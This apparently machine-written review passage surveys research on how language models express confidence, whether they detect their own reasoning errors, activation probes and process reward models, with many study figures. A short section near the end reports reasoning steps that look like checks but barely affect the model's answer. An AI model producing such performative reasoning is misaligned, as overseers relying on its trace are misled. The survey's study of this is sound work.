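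If the formats measured the same confidence, they would put the answers in a similar order. The researchers checked this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Before the study, they set 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as equivalent.

| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Percentage and label | 0.126 |
| Percentage and decision to pass | −0.069 |
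| Label and decision to pass | 0.247 |

Part of this is explained by the narrow range of the percentages. Most were 90 or higher, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. But the formats also conflict outright. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90% or more, although the scoring rule made answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. Labels correlated with the decision somewhat better than percentages did, but still weakly (0.247).

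The labels had low calibration error but about half the resolution of agreement among ten sampled answers. Murphy's decomposition, which splits the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, offers a way to check the figures for the 842 questions with all three signals. The models answered 28.15% of these questions correctly, so the uncertainty term is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023.

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Reliability − resolution + 0.2023 | Reported Brier score |
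|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1724 | 0.1713 |
| Classifier using the model's internal state | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1529 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1466 | 0.1465 |

The sums match the reported scores to within about 0.001. Some mismatch is normal, because the researchers sorted the scores into ten bins and the formula is exact only if all items in a bin have the same score. Compared with a constant forecast of 28%, which would score 0.2023, labels lower the Brier score by 15% and agreement lowers it by 28%. Agreement takes about ten times as much computation.

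The researchers appear to have recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set. This lowers calibration error by design, so the labels' low error doesn't show that the models used them in a calibrated way. Recalibration can also add resolution to pooled results, because the corrected scores will be higher for an easy set than for a hard one even if the labels don't distinguish good answers from bad within either set. The 15% may therefore overstate what the labels contributed.

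Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found saturation in all seven instruction-tuned models tested, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and stated its confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models gave more than 500 answers each without ever stating a confidence below 50%.

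The few lower percentages still provided some information. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and the average percentage across the models had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. But no threshold can separate answers that a model has given the same percentage. Cacioli had the models choose the most probable token at every step, and notes that sampling or a more elaborate prompt might produce more varied percentages.

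Cacioli also tested whether labels would solve the problem, using ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Instead, the prompt made the models' answers worse. Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, according to the detailed results (the abstract says six). A sixth model produced usable output for only 13.5% of the questions and got a quarter of those right. The seventh was still 65% accurate, but only 30.7% of its output was usable.

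The wording of the prompt is a likely explanation. The percentage version told the models that they were answering trivia questions and should state their confidence after the answer. The label version told them to classify their confidence in "the answer above", without reasoning or explanation, and never asked them to answer the question. Many models may simply have followed the instruction. Cacioli therefore attributes the failure to this prompt and does not conclude that labels are unsuitable in general. The labels that Ghosh and colleagues used didn't cause such a collapse, so the result is mainly a warning that asking for confidence can change the task.

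### What changes when the wording changes

The choice of numerical scale may also matter. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) has models state their confidence as whole numbers between different lower and upper limits, then converts these numbers to a common range and measures how well they separate right from wrong answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite that study as evidence that stated confidence changes with the response scale.

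Kim and Kang's experiment helps explain why comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities have led to different conclusions. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. For each question, they kept the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the answer's token probability.

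When the answer followed only the bare question, its average token probability was 0.149 and the average AUROC was 0.568. When it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, the averages were 0.732 and 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, so on average it ranked answers better than token probability did after the bare question, and worse than token probability did after the original prompt. The change of prompt clearly changed which signal had the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations. Claims that either signal is better are therefore hard to interpret without the full prompt.

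The models also rated answers supplied to them. Each correct answer was paired with a wrong one that a different model had given to the same question. The correct answer received higher confidence in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. With ties counted as half, choosing the answer with higher confidence would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the standard form received 11 percentage points more confidence than the first listed alternative, while correct answers received only 6 points more than plausible wrong ones.

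The gap between 0.702 and 55% suggests that stated confidence reflects the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme case, a score that depends only on how hard the question is. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score can help a system decide which questions to pass on to a person, but it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, which a program searching for a good solution constantly has to do.

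They then measured real signals from 11 models. For each question, they sampled ten answers and compared the confidence in answers with different meanings, subtracting the variation among answers with the same meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the confidence that models stated in writing differed by 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on a set of questions about less well-known facts. P(True), a probability read from the model, differed by 0.18 and 0.25. Its average AUROC was also higher, at 0.73 against 0.64 on SciQ and 0.80 against 0.66 on the less well-known facts.

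Xia and colleagues also found that stated confidence hardly changed when they reworded the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". This stability doesn't show that the scores are informative, since a model that always writes "95%" would be perfectly stable. Xia and colleagues also did not change the request for confidence, which is the part that Ghosh and colleagues varied when they found such poor agreement.

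### Newer models

Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and small models may be poor at judging themselves for reasons that do not apply to larger ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 100 trivia questions, excluding one because its answer was disputed. Both models stated their confidence as a number with each answer.

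These numbers were far more informative than those of the small models. AUROC was 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash, and ECE was 0.048 and 0.029. The models got 92% and 91% of the questions right, so giving those percentages as the confidence for every answer would have produced Brier scores of about 0.074 and 0.083. The stated numbers did better, scoring 0.049 and 0.042. A direct comparison with the small models is difficult because the two newer ones made only eight and nine errors, so a different rating for one wrong answer can noticeably change the AUROC.

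Agreement among repeated answers was the weakest signal here, with an AUROC of 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash, although it was the best in the Qwen2.5 study. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with only three others instead of sampling ten, which makes the signal coarser. The models also repeated some of their mistakes, and more samples would not reveal an error that a model makes every time. In two of Claude's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine, all three additional answers agreed with the wrong one.

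Rewording the question still changed the scores. The researchers kept the answers fixed and asked for the probability of being correct in different words. They also asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from 100%. Depending on the model and the wording, four to nine of the 99 answers crossed an 80% threshold. That is a small share of the answers, but about as many as a model got wrong in the whole test. A threshold chosen with one prompt should therefore be rechecked before it is used with another.

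Meyer and colleagues also show that faulty answer keys can make models look overconfident, because confident, correct answers get marked wrong. The automatic check marked four correct DeepSeek answers and three correct Claude answers as wrong, in one case because the model wrote "James Hazell" and the key listed only "Hazell". This matters more for strong models, which make fewer real errors, so faulty keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

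This experiment included no labels. GPT-5.2 is the most recent of the models that rated answers in both words and percentages, but its test measured the effect of apparent authorship. It is therefore unknown whether labels from today's strongest models would match their percentages.

### Numerical forecasts by AI systems

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence that numbers from current AI systems can be informative. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which developers enter bots and professional human forecasters answer a subset of the questions (*FutureEval*, 2026). Questions in the spring 2026 contest included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The bots could not have memorized the outcomes, because these were unknown when the bots made their forecasts.

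Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. But in the summer 2026 contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

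A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. This comparison is less certain because the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

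These forecasts involve more than asking a model how sure it is. The leading system on ForecastBench, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before producing a final probability. The forecasts also concern events in the world, and a system that predicts car sales well may still misjudge whether its own arithmetic is correct.

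However, the results count against the idea that language models are inherently unable to use numerical probabilities well. They also affect how much information would be lost by switching to labels. In the study of rounded human forecasts, replacing percentages with seven equal ranges barely reduced the accuracy of untrained people but reduced that of superforecasters considerably. If the best AI systems make distinctions as fine as those of the people they now match in accuracy, labels would discard useful information, though very little would be lost for a small model that writes "95%" after almost every answer.

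## Whether models detect errors in their own steps

A rating of a finished answer doesn't show where to backtrack, so some systems have the model state its confidence after every step and reconsider when that confidence drops. This can work only if confidence drops at errors and the model can correct an error once it has been alerted.

### Confidence at the first wrong step

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested these two conditions separately. Four open models made 15,200 attempts at school arithmetic and competition problems. After each step, the model wrote two percentages, one for its confidence in that step and one for its confidence that every step so far was correct (the on-track rating).

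Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each attempt. It was given the problem, a reference solution and the correct answer, but not the model's percentages. Its instructions were not to count a correct deduction from an earlier wrong number as a new error.

Theron tested this judge on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, the benchmark with labelled errors. The judge identified the exact step in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions, came within one step in 94, and correctly found no error in 97 of the 100 sound ones. Theron also searched 30 of the experiment's own failed attempts by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and chose the same step as the judge in 28. All 30 had wrong answers, so only the ProcessBench test provides evidence that the judge rarely reports errors in sound solutions. Placing an error one step too early or late would hardly affect the results, because average confidence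 was almost the same on the steps before and after.

The analysis covers problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. This left 3,873 attempts, of which 2,017 contained an error.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 (14.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on-track rating at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track rating in error-free attempts | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
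| First errors where the rating fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Comparable sound steps with such a fall | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC among steps at the same position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The last row corrects for a step's position by comparing only steps with the same number. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so late steps were off track more often than early ones. A step's number alone therefore predicted whether it was off track with an AUROC of 0.692 to 0.739, better than any model's ratings. When only steps with the same number are compared, the ratings are at or barely above chance.

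Phi-4 solved the most problems but gave the least informative ratings, so greater skill at mathematics did not bring better error detection. However, the evidence on Phi-4 is limited because it comes from only 66 flawed attempts at 25 problems.

The on-track ratings also did not reflect accumulating risk. If each step rating assumes that the earlier steps are right, the on-track rating should equal the product of the step ratings. At the first error, Qwen's on-track rating was on average 9.2 points above this product and almost the same as its rating for the latest step.

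Leaving out very easy and very hard problems probably lowered the AUROC, because stated confidence partly reflects difficulty. However, sensitivity to difficulty would not help a system find errors within a problem.

### Doubt inserted from outside

To test whether the model repairs its errors, Theron cut attempts off just after the first wrong step, replaced both ratings with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own ratings and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", with the number of the wrong step. In half of the runs, the prompt also included a rule that the model should re-examine earlier steps if its on-track rating was below 50%. The table shows how often the model then reached the correct answer.

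| Text after the wrong step | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own ratings, no rule | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 95%, no rule | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 10%, no rule | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Sentence, no rule | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 95%, with rule | 23.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 10%, with rule | 38.0% | 32.5% | 9.4% | 38.5% |
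| Sentence, with rule | 39.1% | 33.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% |

Without the rule, the models made corrections 3.7 to 22.5 points more often with the 10% tag than with the 95% tag. The two tags have the same format, so the models must have responded to the number itself. So these models can act on low confidence, even though they almost never express it.

The sentence expresses doubt in words, while the 10% tag expresses it as a number. Without the rule, the sentence produced about 5 to 19 points more corrections than the tag. With the rule, the difference fell to about 1 point for Qwen and Llama and 4 to 5 points for Mistral and Phi-4. The rule barely changed the results for the sentence, which already implies that the model should look again. Much of the advantage of words here therefore seems to come from making the required action clear, which a prompt can also do for a number.

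The two warnings also differ in content, because the sentence states that the step is wrong, while the 10% score leaves some chance that it is right. Neither explains the mistake, so the experiment compares a verdict with a score and does not test critiques.

Theron concludes that the main obstacle to self-correction is detecting errors, not repairing them. The results only partly support this, because no warning raised the success rate above 43%. With the 10% tag and the rule, 92.3% of Llama's continuations contained words such as "mistake" or "recalculate", but only 32.5% reached the right answer.

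Starting again may often work better than continuing from a flagged step. Theron's counts imply that the models answered correctly in about 42% to 61% of all analysed attempts at these problems, and each model's rate was higher than its best result after a warning. The comparison is somewhat biased towards fresh attempts, because flawed attempts are more common on the harder problems.

### The cost of doubting a sound step

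A real monitor will sometimes raise false alarms. Theron measured the harm they cause by inserting the same tags into attempts that had no errors up to that point.

| Model | Correct after 95%, no rule | Correct after 10%, no rule | Break-even precision, no rule | Correct after 95%, with rule | Correct after 10%, with rule | Break-even precision, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 89.1% | 35.8% | 89.8% | 84.0% | 27.7% |
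| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56.0% | 76.2% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% | 69.3% | 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.8% | 75.7% | 44.6% | 90.3% | 81.2% | 20.5% |

Precision is the share of a monitor's warnings that point to real errors. The break-even precision is the loss on sound steps divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on wrong steps, the same formula as the intervention threshold *D* ÷ (*D* + *E*). For Llama with the rule, doubt causes a loss of 22.8 points on sound steps and a gain of 15.9 on wrong ones, so at least 59% of warnings must be right to break even. Phi-4's break-even precision of 20.5% is unreliable because its loss on sound steps was not statistically significant.

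These thresholds may be too low because they are based on comparing the 10% tag with a 95% tag. Without intervention, the model keeps its own ratings, and Llama recovered slightly more often with its own ratings than with the 95% tag. Compared with those ratings, the 10% tag without the rule raises recovery by 7.4 points instead of 10.2. If the harm to sound steps stays at 13.0 points, the break-even precision rises from 56% to 64%.

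Llama's own ratings could not meet either threshold in normal use. They fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of first errors and 4.1% of comparable sound steps. If one step in five were a first error, only about 35% of these falls would occur at first errors. A monitor that relied on such falls would miss more than 90% of first errors.

False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. Theron calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has only a 77% chance of reaching an error at step 6 without a false alarm.

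Models repaired more errors with the warning sentence than with the 10% tag, but the sentence might also cause them to abandon more correct work. Theron never added it to a correct step, so we can't calculate its break-even precision.

### Scoring each step or the whole response

Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) give a more favourable account of self-evaluation in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*. They report that scoring each step generally detects errors better than giving the whole response one score. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on school arithmetic problems solved with a calculator (GSM8K) and on series of questions about a text (CoQA). GPT-5 labelled the errors, and the researchers checked 100 samples from each task and found the labels more than 96% accurate.

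The table shows AUROC for four of the methods they compared.

| Source of the score | GSM8K, whole response | GSM8K, each step | CoQA, whole response | CoQA, each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama prompted as a separate grader | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini prompted as a grader | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
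| Llama trained to output a score | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

Mavi and colleagues' result differs from Theron's mainly because they define self-evaluation differently. They use the term for a whole system that may include a separate scorer, and their best results come from a second model trained on labelled errors. On arithmetic, the solving model's stated confidence was close to chance with either method, much as Theron found.

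Whether it is better to score each step or the whole response also depends on the task. The CoQA conversations had an average of 13.5 questions, and the model answered every question correctly in only 16.1% of conversations. A single score for such a conversation has to summarise many separate answers, which gives an advantage to scoring them one at a time. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini did much better when it scored the whole solution, perhaps because later steps and the final answer helped it recognise a mistake.

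Scoring steps was most useful when flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, which happened in 60 of 879 arithmetic problems. The trained scorer detected 37% of these cases when it scored the whole response and 60% when it scored each step. The model's own stated confidence detected 5% when given for the whole response and none when given for each step.

### Entropy and perplexity

A model's token probabilities can show uncertainty that its text doesn't express. One measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities *p*, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads more widely. Another is perplexity, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. It is 2 if each of those tokens had a probability of one half, and higher if they were less probable. Averaging the entropy over a step's tokens, or computing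 their perplexity, gives the step a score without prompting the model to evaluate it.

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, tested such signals on steps that three models wrote for three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC values for entropy. Those for perplexity were within 0.03 of them.

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) | University-level problems (MinervaMATH) |
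|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.606 | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.640 | 0.574 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.717 | 0.554 | 0.537 |

Entropy thus gave some indication of errors in easy problems but little in hard ones, where a warning would be most useful. For Qwen, the correlation between entropy and the step labels fell from 0.52 on school arithmetic to 0.25 on competition problems.

These figures are slightly higher than those for stated confidence in Theron's experiment, but the two studies are hard to compare. Ma and colleagues took their labels from a process reward model, so their AUROC measures agreement with another model's judgement. They also didn't compare steps at the same position, and doing so made a large difference in Theron's data.

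Ma and colleagues tried to improve the signals by adding a share of the later steps' scores to each step's score. This raised AUROC in 68.5% of 54 combinations of model, problem set and signal. A step's position may explain part of the improvement. When scores are positive, early steps receive higher totals because more steps follow them, and early steps are also less likely to be off track.

Entropy was also a poor way to choose between solutions. When Qwen wrote six solutions to each school arithmetic problem, picking the one with the lowest average entropy gave the correct answer 56.4% of the time, while taking the most common answer did so 86.8% of the time. On the university-level problems, both methods scored 10.7%.

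### How a stated confidence arises

Stated confidence could be weak because the model makes up a number only when asked. Researchers test this by examining the model's activations, the internal values its layers compute as they process text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B's short answers to trivia questions, focusing on the activations at the line break just after each answer. A model processes text from left to right, so a later request for confidence cannot affect those activations.

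In the clearest experiment, they copied the activations at this line break from a question the model had answered with low stated confidence to the same place in a question it had answered with high stated confidence. The model's confidence in the second answer fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised the model's confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the activations at the line break seem to encode an evaluation of the answer as well as its content.

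The researchers also blocked the model from using parts of the text when it wrote its rating. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant position. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, roughly twice as many as blocking an irrelevant position. So the model appears to evaluate its answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

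The researchers found the stored evaluation whether the model expressed confidence as labels, percentages or digits, which suggests that all three formats draw on the same internal source. AUROC was also similar, at 0.71 for labels and 0.68 for digits, though the prompts differed. Switching between words and numbers may change how much of the evaluation reaches the reader, but it probably doesn't reveal a different kind of knowledge.

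The stored evaluation also contains information that the answer's token probabilities do not. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on those probabilities.

However, such an evaluation may not estimate correctness accurately. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas fitted to a model's activations. One probe predicted how often the model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. Both worked reasonably well in Qwen2.5-7B, explaining 55% and 85% of the variation respectively, but they relied on almost unrelated patterns. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04.

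The similarity between the activation patterns for high confidence and high accuracy also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the patterns were weakly aligned in one layer, with a similarity of 0.26. When it also asked the model to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning cannot have caused the reversal, though preparing for two tasks might have.

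They then adjusted the activations so that the stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's prediction. On competition mathematics, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The model still writes the percentage, but a probe fitted to known outcomes determines what it should be, so these results don't show that the model can produce a calibrated score unaided.

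A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that stated confidence may reflect a model's willingness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate request, they saw their answers again and decided whether to show each one to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The rating format did not significantly affect this gap.

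Even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it would predict whether a model answers better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities, which were the best available predictor of correctness in the four models without extended reasoning. The remaining part of the label ratings predicted the decision to answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In these models, a label such as "fairly confident" seems to partly reflect a tendency to give the answer, regardless of whether the evidence supports it.

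### Missing or only unreported

Better training or a probe could extract information about a model's errors if the model contains it, but otherwise changing how the model words or scores its confidence won't help. Results for whole answers mostly suggest that models have some information they don't report. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for entropy and up to 0.837 for a probe. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.774 on new questions, so the model could express more than it originally did.

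*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for mathematical reasoning. The researchers fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-3B's activations at the end of complete solutions and tested it on 200 other problems.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.823 |
| P(True) | 0.721 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

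The model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 on average and its correct ones 4.87 on a five-point scale. A probe that used only the first step scored 0.787. The researchers take this to mean that the model detects its errors internally while expressing confidence in them.

The probe may instead be responding to the difficulty of the problem. A model's activations can show signs of difficulty at the first step even if the model hasn't detected a particular mistake. Using the probe to choose between solutions to the same problem can separate these explanations. Yuan and colleagues had the model write 12 solutions to each problem, and at least one was correct for 88% of the problems. Choosing with the probe gave 62% correct answers, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. A probe that could reliably identify flawed reasoning should have done far better. On 18 problems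 with both right and wrong solutions, the probe gave the wrong ones higher error scores on average, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for difficulty by using two versions of each problem, a chain of two to four calculations. In one version, they replaced a correct intermediate answer with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to it or multiplying it by 10. A probe distinguished the altered versions from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. But the same probe was close to chance at predicting which altered chains would end in a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence took only two values, and the error rates at those values were nearly the same.

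This is good evidence that a model's activations can indicate that a number in the text is wrong. But the researchers wrote the errors, so the models had not generated them as plausible continuations. In Theron's experiment, the models made their own errors, and the misunderstanding that caused a mistake could also have kept the model from detecting it.

Other results show less unreported information. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's probe predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66, about as well as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 study of a forecasting model, found that a probe and stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well (0.756 and 0.758). The probe's only advantage was better calibration, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Recalibrating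 the stated confidence could correct this without access to the model's activations.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also tested whether the evaluation stored after an answer helps with correction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, they asked models to check their answers and then correct them. Activations just after the answer predicted which errors a model would detect, even after accounting for its stated confidence. They also predicted which errors it could correct, while none of the outward signals did. The activations therefore held useful information that neither a confidence label nor a percentage conveyed.

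There is thus fairly strong evidence that models contain unreported information about which questions they are likely to get wrong, but much weaker evidence that they contain such information about which of their own steps are wrong. Theron's experiment cannot settle whether they have this information about steps because it did not measure activations or token probabilities. It also did not show a model its own steps in a new request, which would reveal whether the difficulty comes from rating steps while solving.

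### Reasoning models

Theron's four models lack the training that leads current reasoning models to check their work and backtrack at length. Several of the studies discussed here run parts of Theron's test on reasoning models, but none runs the full test, which combines ratings after each step, located errors and inserted doubt.

Kumaran's study of commitment tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B) on four sets of questions, including the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence was a better predictor of the decision to answer than of correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median gap of 0.16, so extended reasoning did not remove the pattern. But token probabilities predict correctness poorly in these models, because uncertainty is spread over a long trace. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities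 did in four of seven comparisons, so controlling for token probabilities is a less convincing test here.

Smaller reasoning models show a similar gap between what can be detected in their activations and what they write. Yuan and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.852 on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But on the 14 problems with both right and wrong solutions, the probe did not give the wrong ones higher error scores, so it may again have been detecting problem difficulty rather than errors. Goel and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning on their altered calculations. Their probe still detected the inserted errors, but the model's highest token entropy was usually lower after an error than without one, so using high entropy to flag errors would have done worse than chance (AUROC 0.308).

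Reasoning models also express doubt without being asked, by writing that they should reconsider or by going back to an earlier step. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared such remarks in DeepSeek-R1 with a probe's estimate of the model's confidence in its final answer. Reconsiderations made up 1.4% of the steps in responses where the probe showed at least 90% confidence throughout, and 3.2% in the others. These remarks therefore reflect internal uncertainty to some extent, but they are rare in both groups, so their absence is weak evidence that a step is sound.

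Other steps may look like reasoning without affecting the result. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps that it classed as confabulated. The model's favoured answer never changed during these steps, and its probability moved by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of them. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a check did nothing useful, since checking a correct answer should leave it in place. But a controller that counted every such step as a successful check would be relying on text that had almost no effect on the model's answer.

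## Graders that write a critique and graders that only output a score

A system that can't rely on a model's own confidence to find errors can use a separate grader. In the tests by Mavi and colleagues, a second model trained on labelled errors gave the best results. A process reward model is a trained grader that judges every step of a solution, not only its final answer. Some output only a score, while others write a critique first, so comparing them can help show what the critique adds.

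### How a grader scores a step

The simpler kind is a classifier. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the classifier takes the problem and all steps up to the current one, and computes a single raw value *f*, which can be any number. A sigmoid function then converts this value into a score between 0 and 1:

*r* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*))

A raw value of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a raw value of −2.4 gives 0.08, the score the trained grader gave the wrong step in the library example.

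During training, each step has a label *y*, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Training usually minimizes either the logarithmic score, −*y* log *r* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*), or the Brier score, (*r* − *y*)², for each step. Both are proper scoring rules, so the classifier does best by outputting the true probability that a step is labeled "correct". If the labels record whether continuations reached the right answer, this probability is a forecast of reaching that answer, not a measure of the step's validity.

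Other classifiers learn from pairs of steps, one better than the other. Their training loss depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. These scores can rank steps, but they need calibration before a system can compare them with a threshold.

A classifier will output a number for any partial solution, even if its training has given that number no meaning. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested ordinary reward models, which learn from pairs of complete responses. They picked the better of two complete responses 84% to 94% of the time, but only 48% to 60% of the time when they scored the first half of each. Nikulkov then added terms to the training loss that pull the score at every point towards the score of the finished response. This raised accuracy on half-responses to between 58% and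 89%, depending on the model, and barely changed accuracy on complete ones. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's scores fluctuated throughout, while the new model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number.

The second kind of process reward model is generative: it writes a critique of the step and then a verdict. A program can use the verdict's probability as the score, as it does for P(True). The model computes that probability from text that includes the critique, so the critique affects the score. A search program can rank steps by the score, and a model can use the critique to revise the solution.

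### How ProcessBench tests graders

ProcessBench is a widely used test of graders. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad level. Twelve models wrote the solutions, and human experts marked the first wrong step in each or noted that there was none. The grader has to do the same.

Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the exact first wrong step, and *b* the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The benchmark combines them in an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

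F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

A grader that accepts every solution has *b* = 100% and *a* = 0, so its F1 is 0. With *a* = 50% and *b* = 90%, F1 is 64%, lower than the ordinary average of 70%, because the harmonic mean of two unequal numbers is closer to the smaller one.

Testing a classifier this way requires a threshold, so that a program can report the first step that scores below it. F1 therefore measures how well the classifier locates errors at one threshold. It doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the step is correct, or whether the scores would still be useful if the consequences of a mistake changed.

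### Verdicts with and without a rationale

Rahman and colleagues used ProcessBench to test whether writing a rationale makes a grader more accurate. They trained two graders from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One wrote only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. The other wrote a rationale before each step verdict.

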